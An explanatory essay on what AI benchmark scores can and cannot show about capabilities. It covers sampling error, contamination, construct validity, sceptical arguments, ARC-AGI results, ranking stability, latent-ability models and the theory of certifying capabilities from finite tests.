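# Benchmark Scores and the Verification of AI Capabilities

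## What is a benchmark score, and what is a capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One benchmark might contain several thousand school mathematics problems, and another might contain a few hundred bugs in real software for the system to fix. The system attempts every item, and a checker (an answer key, a set of software tests, or a human grader) marks each attempt right or wrong. The score is the share of attempts marked right.

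People usually look at a benchmark score to find out whether a system can do mathematics or repair software, including in cases it hasn't been tested on. A claim that it can is a capability claim, and the full range of tasks the claim covers, tested or not, is its task family. Much of the argument over AI benchmarks is about inferring the capability claim from the score. Some sceptics hold that no such inference is possible, and that a score measures only how well a system fits the test.

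### Training data, test data and the held-out test

Most of the systems discussed here are built on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing called training data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions closely match that data. A large model can do this partly by storing passages nearly whole, so its score on test items that were in its training data may reflect memorization rather than skill.

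The standard remedy is a held-out test, made of items that developers set aside before training and use only for measurement. Developers also have to avoid using these items to choose between models. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a model, scores them all on the same 500 items and releases the best. Part of the winner's lead comes from luck with those particular questions, even though no version trained on them. If all twenty had a true success rate of 90%, and their luck were independent, the best of them would score about 92.5% on average.

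Models train on text from the web, where public benchmarks often end up. When test items, their answers or close copies appear in training data, this is called contamination. One way to avoid it is to test models on datasets that their developers cannot access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now does this, the news outlet PYMNTS reported in July 2026 in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

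### What random sampling allows

Once the items are clean, what a score estimates depends on how the items were chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that they are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This population, in which some kinds of question are more common than others, is the test distribution. The score is the system's average over the sampled items, and it estimates the system's average success rate over the whole population.

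Take a system that answers 450 of 500 items correctly. Its score p is 0.90. For items marked simply right or wrong, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate through the luck of the draw, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.90 × 0.10/500) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.6 points, from 87.4% to 92.6%. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times with 500 fresh items each time, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true rate. The number of items sits under a square root, so halving the interval takes 2,000 items and not 1,000.

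The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. Some reading tests ask many questions about each passage, and a system that misreads the passage may miss them all. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. If the 500 items above had been ten questions on each of 50 passages, and the system had got either all ten right or all ten wrong on every passage, the test would have held only 50 independent observations, and the interval would have been plus or minus 8.3 points.

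Even a correct interval describes only one of the quantities a reader might want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates benchmark accuracy, which is success on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is success across the wider population of similar items. The distinction can change a ranking. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

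Generalized accuracy still applies only to items that come from the same source in the same way. If the 500 items were algebra problems in English, the interval of 2.6 points doesn't cover geometry or algebra in Swahili. It also doesn't cover other conditions of use, such as a differently worded request, a missing calculator, or a user who forgets to mention something. A million items of the same kind would shrink the interval almost to nothing, but it still wouldn't cover these cases. The population of items is also partly hypothetical, because benchmark authors write their items or collect them from exams and websites rather than drawing them from a list of all possible questions. In practice, the test distribution is whatever the same process would produce if it continued.

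An average score also depends on the mix of test instances. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes between how well a system does on each instance of a task and the distribution the evaluator samples the instances from. Burden's running example is a system that navigates mazes. If it solves 99% of small mazes and 54% of large ones, the same system scores 90% on a test with 80% small mazes and 63% on a test with 80% large mazes. Burden would prefer evaluators to report something like the largest maze the system reliably solves, which should not change with the mix.

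One system's score on one benchmark is an average under a test distribution. Sceptics sometimes say that it shows only "correlation with a test distribution", but a correlation holds between two quantities that vary together, such as height and weight across a group of people. The sceptical view contains two claims. The first is that the score estimates average success under the test distribution, which is ordinary statistics and which everyone should accept. The second, more substantive claim is that nothing justifies applying the score beyond that distribution, and this does not follow from the first. Sampling theory does not justify doing so, but other evidence might, such as evidence about how the system arrives at its answers.

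### What it means to be capable

Whether a benchmark score can support claims beyond the distribution it was measured on depends on what a capability is. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what being capable means, usually without stating it.

Theories of what a capability is differ considerably. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, defines a capability as average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts that stays well above a baseline, even after small rewordings. Under this definition, a well-sampled score comes close to establishing that a model has a capability, but only because the definition includes the distribution; a different distribution would define a different capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a stricter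 definition, in which a capability is an underlying property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, so a score can only be evidence of a capability.

Philosophers have long analysed human ability by saying that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this analysis to machines, so that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Other work on evaluation has taken up this definition, including *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) and *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing artificial systems for awareness.

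Each part of the definition is there to prevent a mistake, which Harding and Sharadin illustrate with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so he must succeed reliably. Bad light could make an expert fail, so it is enough that he would succeed under some suitable set of conditions. For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each next word. Kevin could also score highly by coincidence, without judging authenticity at all. He might have seen these very vases before with their labels, or he might be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn. Success therefore counts only when he was trying to judge authenticity.

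A model tries to do X, in a thin sense that requires no will or intention, when being directed at X best explains its output. Harding and Sharadin propose testing for this by editing the input. The output should change when an edit changes the task and stay the same when it doesn't. Suppose a model outputs 57 when given 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the output, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever comes next. The model still outputs 57, which is correct, but replacing 23 with 24 no longer changes the output, so the answer is not evidence of addition. The test does not require correct answers. A model that output 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34 could well be trying to add and failing.

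An evaluation along these lines runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that fail the test for trying, and looks for a set of conditions in which the rest are reliably correct. This account helps explain refusals, since safety training that teaches a model to decline requests for hate speech mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves its ability to write hate speech intact. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that ordinary use does not reveal, and it has its own practical difficulties.

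### Objections to the conditional account

The best-known objection to the original analysis comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. In his example, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, a man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets because they remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able. Harding and Sharadin see the same problem for models. If safety training were so perfect that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech, the conditional might still be true of the model, although the ability seems to be gone. One possible repair is to require that the model have a practically available action, meaning one with a real probability of occurring, that would typically bring about the result. For dangerous abilities, it may be safer to keep the original verdict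 that the model has the ability, since further training can easily undo the safety training of current models.

Other counterexamples concern single attempts. A good golfer can miss an easy putt despite having the ability to make it, and a hopeless darts player can hit the bull once without having the ability. The word "reliably" handles both cases, but reliability requires a pass mark and a range of cases. Harding and Sharadin accept that the pass mark varies with the capability, since a single instance of hate speech may be cause for concern. The range is a bigger problem, because "reliably, across questions" is again a statement about a population of questions, of which an evaluator sees only a sample. The conditional account clarifies what a capability claim means and rules out some successes as evidence, but it doesn't settle how far a claim may extend beyond the tested questions.

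Its test for trying also has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin point out themselves. The test relies only on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every case. In translation, nearly any edit to the text changes the task, so there are almost no harmless edits to try. It is also unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out a memorised answer. Discarding outputs is risky because an evaluator could turn 90% into 100% by deciding afterwards that the 50 failures in the earlier example were not real attempts. The criterion therefore has to be fixed in advance.

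Some disagreements about ability end once people say which kind they mean. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve but no present opportunity to use it. Conversely, if Kevin works for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has memorised, he can do that job well without the general ability to do it with other vases. A model that has memorised every question its users will ask is in the same position.

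### Performance and competence

Much of this rests on an older distinction in linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or has the capacity to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and shows how it helped the study of infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They had some understanding of falling objects, but their poor motor control had hidden it.

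Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without reference to knowledge, which some would deny that machines have. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They cite a study by Hu and Frank in which models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Commenting on grammar is an additional task, so failing at it is weak evidence that a model is insensitive to grammar. Conversely, a giant table of memorised sums would pass many addition tests, but Millière and Rathkopf deny it competence at addition because it could not handle a new sum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that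 a single test result can neither establish a capacity nor prove its absence.

Without a second test that removes the suspected obstacle, the distinction could excuse any failure. To find out whether chimpanzees lacked language or only the vocal tract for it, researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that the competence was missing. A retest of language models pointed to the opposite conclusion. One study had found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

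### Two senses of verification

To verify a claim is to establish that it holds, and in AI the claim may be about an output or a system. Checking an output means establishing that a particular answer is correct, a proof is valid, or a program is free of a given fault. Certifying a capability means establishing that a system would reliably succeed across a task family. If a model is instructed to output 57, anyone can verify that this is the correct answer to 23 + 34, but the check doesn't show whether the model can add. Certifying a capability also doesn't establish that any particular answer is correct, because a system with a true success rate of 90% still gets about one item in ten wrong.

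A benchmark score is easy to confuse with a capability because the score consists of output checks. In the worked example, a checker verified that 450 of 500 answers were correct, which establishes only how the system did on those 500 attempts. If the items are clean and were drawn at random, sampling theory lets us use that result to estimate the system's accuracy on the test distribution. Calling the system good at mathematics is a further claim, which needs evidence that the test measures mathematical ability, a property psychologists call construct validity. People often present the checked answers as if they established the capability. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.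 Each solution may be flawless, but expert-level mathematical reasoning also takes adaptability and common sense, which the problems do not test.

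## Does a score show anything beyond fit to the test distribution?

Sceptics accept that a score can estimate success on further items from the same source, but they argue that it shows nothing more. Fodor (2025) makes this case in detail in *Line Goes Up?* and concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably indicate a language model's general abilities.

### The sceptical case

Fodor notes that developers design and tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Similarly, people who practise parts of an IQ test improve on those parts, but their scores then predict less about how they will do on other tasks. Developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a person. In one experiment Fodor cites, researchers gave language models extra training on the practice portions of reading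 and question-answering benchmarks. Performance doubled, but extra training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others. Developers can fit a model to a benchmark this way even if no test answers have leaked, though contamination adds to the problem.

Fodor also doubts that a task measures intelligence in a machine just because it takes intelligence in a person. Chess programs beat people without being able to do much else. The paper introducing FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very hard mathematics problems, says the problems demand deep theoretical understanding. Fodor replies that they may demand it only of people, since every answer is a number and nobody grades the reasoning. Results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, offer some support for his view. Human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. Language models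 scored about the same on both sets, so whatever made a question hard for people did not make it harder for the models.

His clearest example is an experiment with BERT, an early language model. Researchers trained it on logic problems, and it scored almost perfectly on held-out problems generated by the same method. Its accuracy dropped on problems generated by a slightly different method, falling close to chance on the harder ones, even though both methods drew on the same space of problems and people could not see any overall difference between the two sets. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first method instead of the logic.

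Most of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, and the newer ones among them did better. In a study of school arithmetic, adding an irrelevant detail to the questions lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to work through problems step by step, lost 17 points. Fodor expected reasoning models to keep the old weakness because he thought they were recombining steps they had seen in training. Since then, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. That is hard to explain as superficial imitation, so his forecast looks wrong, at least for mathematics. The BERT experiment still shows that a model can score almost perfectly on held-out items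 and fail on other items of the same kind.

A narrower version of the argument accepts that benchmarks can rank methods. Paul's 2026 workshop paper, *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, separates two claims that people base on the same leaderboard. To show that one method beats another, a benchmark only needs to be reliable, meaning that it would produce the same order again. To show that a system has a capability, it needs to be valid, which Paul takes to mean that success generalises beyond the benchmark's distribution.

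Paul predicts that rankings will survive changes that leave a task's structure alone, and that scores will collapse when the structure changes. The first prediction held up across 264,761 paraphrased questions, with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, staying above 0.9. For ten models, that would mean at most two of the 45 pairs switched order. Stable rankings can still hide large differences, since two models that both scored 100% differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing.

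Paul compares a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, with a score of 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. The drop between two versions of the software benchmark SWE-bench was much smaller, from 93.9% to 77.8%, and the rankings stayed the same.

### What became of the ARC-AGI-3 collapse

The 0.37% score is out of date. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the higher-scoring harness by December.

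ARC-AGI-2 sets fixed puzzles, whereas ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and leaves it to discover the goal by playing. Memory matters much more in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI found in July that turning on these two settings tripled GPT-5.6's score. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

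Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 were therefore failures of memory, caused partly by the testers' software. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) instead credits the harness with the high score. But a harness that stores a model's reasoning does not supply any reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even with the standard harness. It also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

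Developers have partly fitted their systems to the new target. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the competition on both benchmarks, which scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics card. Frieder tuned many parts of it for the purpose, but none of its weights were trained on the test games. It learned each game's rules by trying short runs of moves and recording which guesses had failed. The system was therefore fitted to a type of game, which is much broader than a set of games, though how much broader is unclear. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a response to the September result, longtime critic Marcus (2026) calls that system impressive and says the key question is how robust its ability is.

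### Construct validity

Construct validity troubled psychologists long before it troubled AI researchers, because they wanted to measure constructs, such as reasoning or anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to benchmarks with a simple formula,

M(F) ∧ A → I.

Any inference from models' benchmark scores also depends on assumptions. The familiar sampling assumptions are enough to infer that the models would do equally well on more items from the same source. Inferring that the models can reason requires assuming much more, and people who quote benchmark scores seldom spell out those assumptions.

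Most of the extra assumptions fall under a few established kinds of validity. One is content validity, which means that the items cover everything important in the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions therefore use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a benchmark made from them would not show how well a model handles large numbers, which language models tend to struggle with.

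A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same or related abilities, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of unrelated ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates both with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores tracked scores on a geography quiz just as closely, there would be no reason to call what they measure mathematical ability, since it might be a general skill at benchmarks.

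A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outcome people care about. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) points out that someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score needs evidence that models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better. External validity is about whether results hold when the same task is tested in other ways. Engineers have long used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to measure progress in image classification as a whole. This works only if ImageNet results agree with results on other sets of images.

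In these terms, Fodor's complaint that benchmarks have little to do with real tasks is about criterion validity, and BERT's failure on the second set of logic problems shows a lack of external validity. Researchers can check for both kinds of validity.

### How often benchmark authors check

Bean and colleagues tried to find out how often they do. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that did not present a benchmark of language models' capabilities, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445, and answered the same 21 questions about each.

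Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, although almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% sampled any of their items at random, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Some evidence of construct validity was given in 53.4% of the papers. In addition, 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting.

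These percentages are approximate. Second reviewers went over 46 of the papers, and their agreement with the first averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also relied on what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. But the review accepted some weak evidence too, such as a statement that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Still, the figure for random sampling suggests that most benchmarks don't meet the assumption behind ordinary error bars, and even the modest claim that sceptics accept depends on that assumption.

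### What would have to be shown

Freiesleben wants researchers to do most of the work before they write any test items. He borrows the nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955 as a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable things. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place on the map. One well-supported map of human abilities, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, connects reasoning to narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, drawing a conclusion from premises and planning several steps ahead. It also implies that good reasoners should have good working memory and that emotional intelligence should be roughly independent of reasoning.

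With a map, researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and validate it separately. For sequence continuation, they would show that the items represent the task, that the models haven't seen them, and that a second, independently built benchmark gives similar results. If the score is meant to stand in for a practical skill, they would also check that it correlates with that skill. The reasoning score would then be a weighted average of the task scores. Researchers would compute it for many models and check whether it correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence, as the map predicts. If so, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that map.

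A mismatch is harder to interpret. Some studies have found language models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either test might be bad, or perhaps the two abilities don't go together in machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the field has little experience in validating them.

Kearns thinks it is a mistake to start from a map of human abilities at all, since language models are a different kind of system. There is some evidence for this in a study Kearns reviews, which tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not find a version that fitted acceptably. Freiesleben concedes that the map may need redrawing for machines, but he starts with the human one because people who hear that a model can reason assume it has the other abilities that go with reasoning in a person.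 If those abilities don't go together in the model, the word "reason" misleads people, however high the score.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom raises a deeper objection. He holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, and that no correlation, however large, establishes this. Freiesleben answers that such a cause should produce the correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. That seems right, but Freiesleben's standard is still weaker than Borsboom's, because a system could show all the expected correlations for reasons that have nothing to do with how people reason.

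### Rankings as the product

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks without claiming that they measure capabilities. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts nearly all of the critics' points. Researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed on the same items for years, which went against statistical theory. He thinks that, by rights, it shouldn't have worked. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

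Hardt argues that benchmarks have succeeded because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't. Popular image classifiers rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet order matches their order on many other datasets. Their accuracy changes from dataset to dataset, even between similar ones. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific contribution of benchmarks.

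The most demanding test of this used ImageNot, a dataset that researchers assembled from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. They took the main model designs from the ImageNet era and trained each one from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. It seems that years of competition on ImageNet had not merely selected designs that suited its particular photographs.

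The result is good evidence that a benchmark can show something beyond itself, but the finding that carried over was about model designs. The researchers retrained every model on the new data, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier trained on ImageNet would work on ImageNot without retraining. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) distinguishes evaluating methods from evaluating models. A flaw that affects all methods alike, such as a few wrong answers in the key, lowers every score but leaves the order intact, so the methods can still be compared. Anyone who wants to know what a particular model can do needs the score itself to be right.

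Hardt himself gives reasons why rankings of language models are also less stable. Developers train on different and largely undisclosed text, so a weaker model may come out ahead because it was better prepared for the test. He suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Also, when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones, a problem familiar from voting theory.

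Even a perfectly stable ranking is weak evidence of capability. Suppose one model scores 84% and another 80% on one benchmark, and they score 3% and 1% on a second. The order is the same, but neither model can do the job on the second benchmark. A company can use a ranking to decide which model to try first, but not to decide whether to trust that model.

### From correlated scores to a shared ability

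Another reply to the sceptic starts from the fact that models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means that both tasks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Two earlier studies, of 29 and 591 models, had found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. The obvious explanation is that models have abilities that help with many tasks.

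Scores on different tasks may also correlate for reasons other than shared abilities. Vocabulary and running speed rise together in children between four and twelve because both increase with age. Model size may similarly raise scores across tasks. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement. The rest could reflect abilities, but it could also reflect better training data or skill at multiple-choice questions, which all 19 tasks used.

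Latent-ability models try to work backwards from scores to the abilities behind them. The best-known family comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. In one common version, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty. α measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 for an item with five options. For such an item, if α is 1 and β is 0, test-takers with abilities of −2, 0 and 2 have about a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of getting it right. Given enough answers from enough test-takers, a statistician can estimate the abilities and difficulties together on a common scale. Composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one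 scale, are likewise based on the assumption that a single number can capture much of what different benchmarks have in common.

The formula also explains Hardt's pattern. If two benchmarks draw on the same ability and one is harder, every model scores lower on the harder one, but the order stays the same. So a fall in scores doesn't by itself show that the first benchmark was invalid. Scores dropped between the two versions of SWE-bench while the rankings stayed the same, which is what a harder test of the same ability would produce. The early drop to near zero on ARC-AGI-3 is more ambiguous, because it could come from a very hard test of the old ability or from a test of a new one.

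Other statistical models allow for several abilities. In a factor model, written B = LF + E, B is the table of every AI model's score on every task. F gives each AI model's level on a few hidden abilities, L gives how much each task depends on each ability, and E is whatever is left over, such as the effects of an oddly worded prompt. Kearns's structured capabilities model also includes each AI model's size, which influences its abilities. Those abilities, plus error, determine its scores. Kearns first transforms the scores with a version of the formula above, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.

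Kearns found that an ordinary factor model, without the stretching or the size term, attributed 72% of the shared variation to one dominant ability. In the structured model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These abilities make some intuitive sense: the first goes with counting and simple parsing, the second with inference and a feel for meaning, and the third, which appears mostly in the largest models, with following a situation through many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was a proxy for size, but a version with stretched scores and no size term gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the stretching alone was enough to break up the dominant ability. Whether language models have one general ability or several depends partly on the scale researchers choose for the scores, which is a reason to be careful about treating a composite index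 as a measurement of a single thing.

### Predicting results on new tasks

If these abilities are more than summaries of old scores, they should predict new ones. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to estimate how it depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone. These errors are on the stretched scale and don't convert simply into percentage points. An earlier method, observational scaling laws, had an error of 1.47. The structured model beat it on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

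Abilities estimated from other tasks clearly helped predict performance, but much more on some tasks than others. The error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 for working out when someone was free to do something. The method also needs weaker models' results on a new task to predict how stronger models will do, so it could not have predicted performance on a task that no model had attempted. All the tasks came from one collection, whose compilers had picked them because models were doing worse than people on them.

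Observational scaling laws have passed a somewhat broader test. Researchers reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model, which kept 96.7% of the variation. They then used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on model size or training compute. On some of the tasks, ability had seemed to appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grew.

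A sceptic can reply that testing on left-out tasks only widens the distribution. Just as items are a sample from a task, tasks are a sample from those that benchmark authors think of testing. Results on left-out tasks support claims about other tasks from that pool, and about other models like the ones in the sample. The sample of tasks is also very small. A benchmark may have thousands of items, but Kearns had 19 tasks, which were not chosen at random.

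This reply is correct about the existing studies, but it can't be extended to every new result. If every task that a score predicts is afterwards counted as part of the distribution, then no result could ever show that a score reaches beyond it, and the sceptic is no longer making a claim about AI systems. To make one, a sceptic has to name the tasks in advance and predict that success will not carry over to them. Paul comes close by predicting collapse wherever the structure of a task changes, but gives no way to recognise such a change before the scores come in. Paul counts both SWE-bench's successor and ARC-AGI-3 as structurally new, yet scores dropped by 16 points on the first and 84 on the second.

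A score can show more than fit to its own test distribution. The ranking of model designs on ImageNet held on ImageNot, and scores on some tasks help predict scores on others. The evidence is much weaker for tasks unlike anything in existing benchmarks, and hardly any of it concerns absolute success rates, which users need to know. Someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms has good reason to shortlist one with a high estimate of reasoning ability, but would still need to test it on tax forms.

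## Can a finite number of tests certify a capability?

Someone who tests a model on tax forms can try only some of them, but wants to know how it will do on the rest. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out when test results support that inference. They found that a finite test can certify a system's average performance, sometimes in many settings at once, but without further knowledge of the system, it cannot certify that the system never fails.

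In this theory, a task is a source of questions and a rule for judging the answers. A capability is any summary of how a model behaves across a whole family of tasks, such as its error rate on each task or on the worst one. An evaluation protocol is a procedure for choosing questions and estimating the capability from the results. It may use earlier answers to choose later questions. A protocol succeeds if, for every model it might be used on, the estimate is very likely to fall within a chosen margin of the true value.

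This definition is simpler than Harding and Sharadin's because it doesn't depend on whether the model was trying or how it reached its answers. A table of memorised answers covering the entire task family would count as fully capable. The theory also makes the evaluator's job easier by assuming that the evaluator knows exactly what the family contains and that the model never changes. Any obstacle that remains under these conditions will also affect real evaluations.

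### Certifying averages in several settings

To estimate a model's average performance on one source of items, an evaluator needs only random sampling, regardless of the model's internals. But a deployed model often receives items from several sources, which Wu and colleagues call environments. Suppose two accounting firms want to use the same model. At the first, 80% of tax forms come from employees and 20% from self-employed people, and at the second the proportions are reversed. The forms are otherwise alike. The firms could run separate tests or share one.

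Let the shared test contain equal numbers of both kinds of form. To estimate the success rate at the first firm, the evaluator weights each result by how common that kind of form is at the firm compared with the test. The weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for an employee's form and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a self-employed person's. If the model gets 90% of employees' forms right and 70% of the others, the estimate is

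0.5 × 1.6 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.86,

which is what the model would average at that firm. Swapping the weights gives 0.74 for the second firm, from the same answers. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

The method costs some precision, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate. Wu and colleagues limit the damage by splitting the results into batches, averaging each batch and taking the median of the averages. They measure the remaining cost with a quantity called the chi-squared radius, written V. For a test distribution q and an environment p, they add up

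q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

over all items z. The total is zero if the environment matches the test, and it grows as the two diverge. V is the total for the worst-matched environment, once the evaluator has picked the test distribution that makes this as small as possible. For the two firms, V is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36. To estimate performance in all m environments to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator needs a number of items at most proportional to

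(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

Suppose that a hundred firms want to use the model, and that employees' forms make up between 20% and 80% of the work at each. V is still 0.36, because no firm's work differs from the test more than that of the first two firms did. With δ at 0.05, the logarithm roughly doubles, so by this formula a hundred firms need about twice as many test forms as two firms.

If instead each of the hundred firms handled a kind of form that no other firm saw, V would be 99, and results on one firm's forms would give no information about another's. Wu and colleagues prove that in such cases the number of items must grow in proportion to m/ε², as if every firm ran its own test. This holds even if the evaluator only wants the error rate at the worst firm.

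The formula is close to the best possible. The logarithm is sometimes unavoidable, and so is V, provided that no environment puts far more weight than the test does on very rare items. Otherwise, the chi-squared measure can overstate the difficulty. Suppose one in a thousand of a firm's forms is of a kind that makes up only one in a billion test forms. Those forms add about 1,000 to the firm's chi-squared total, but they can change its success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

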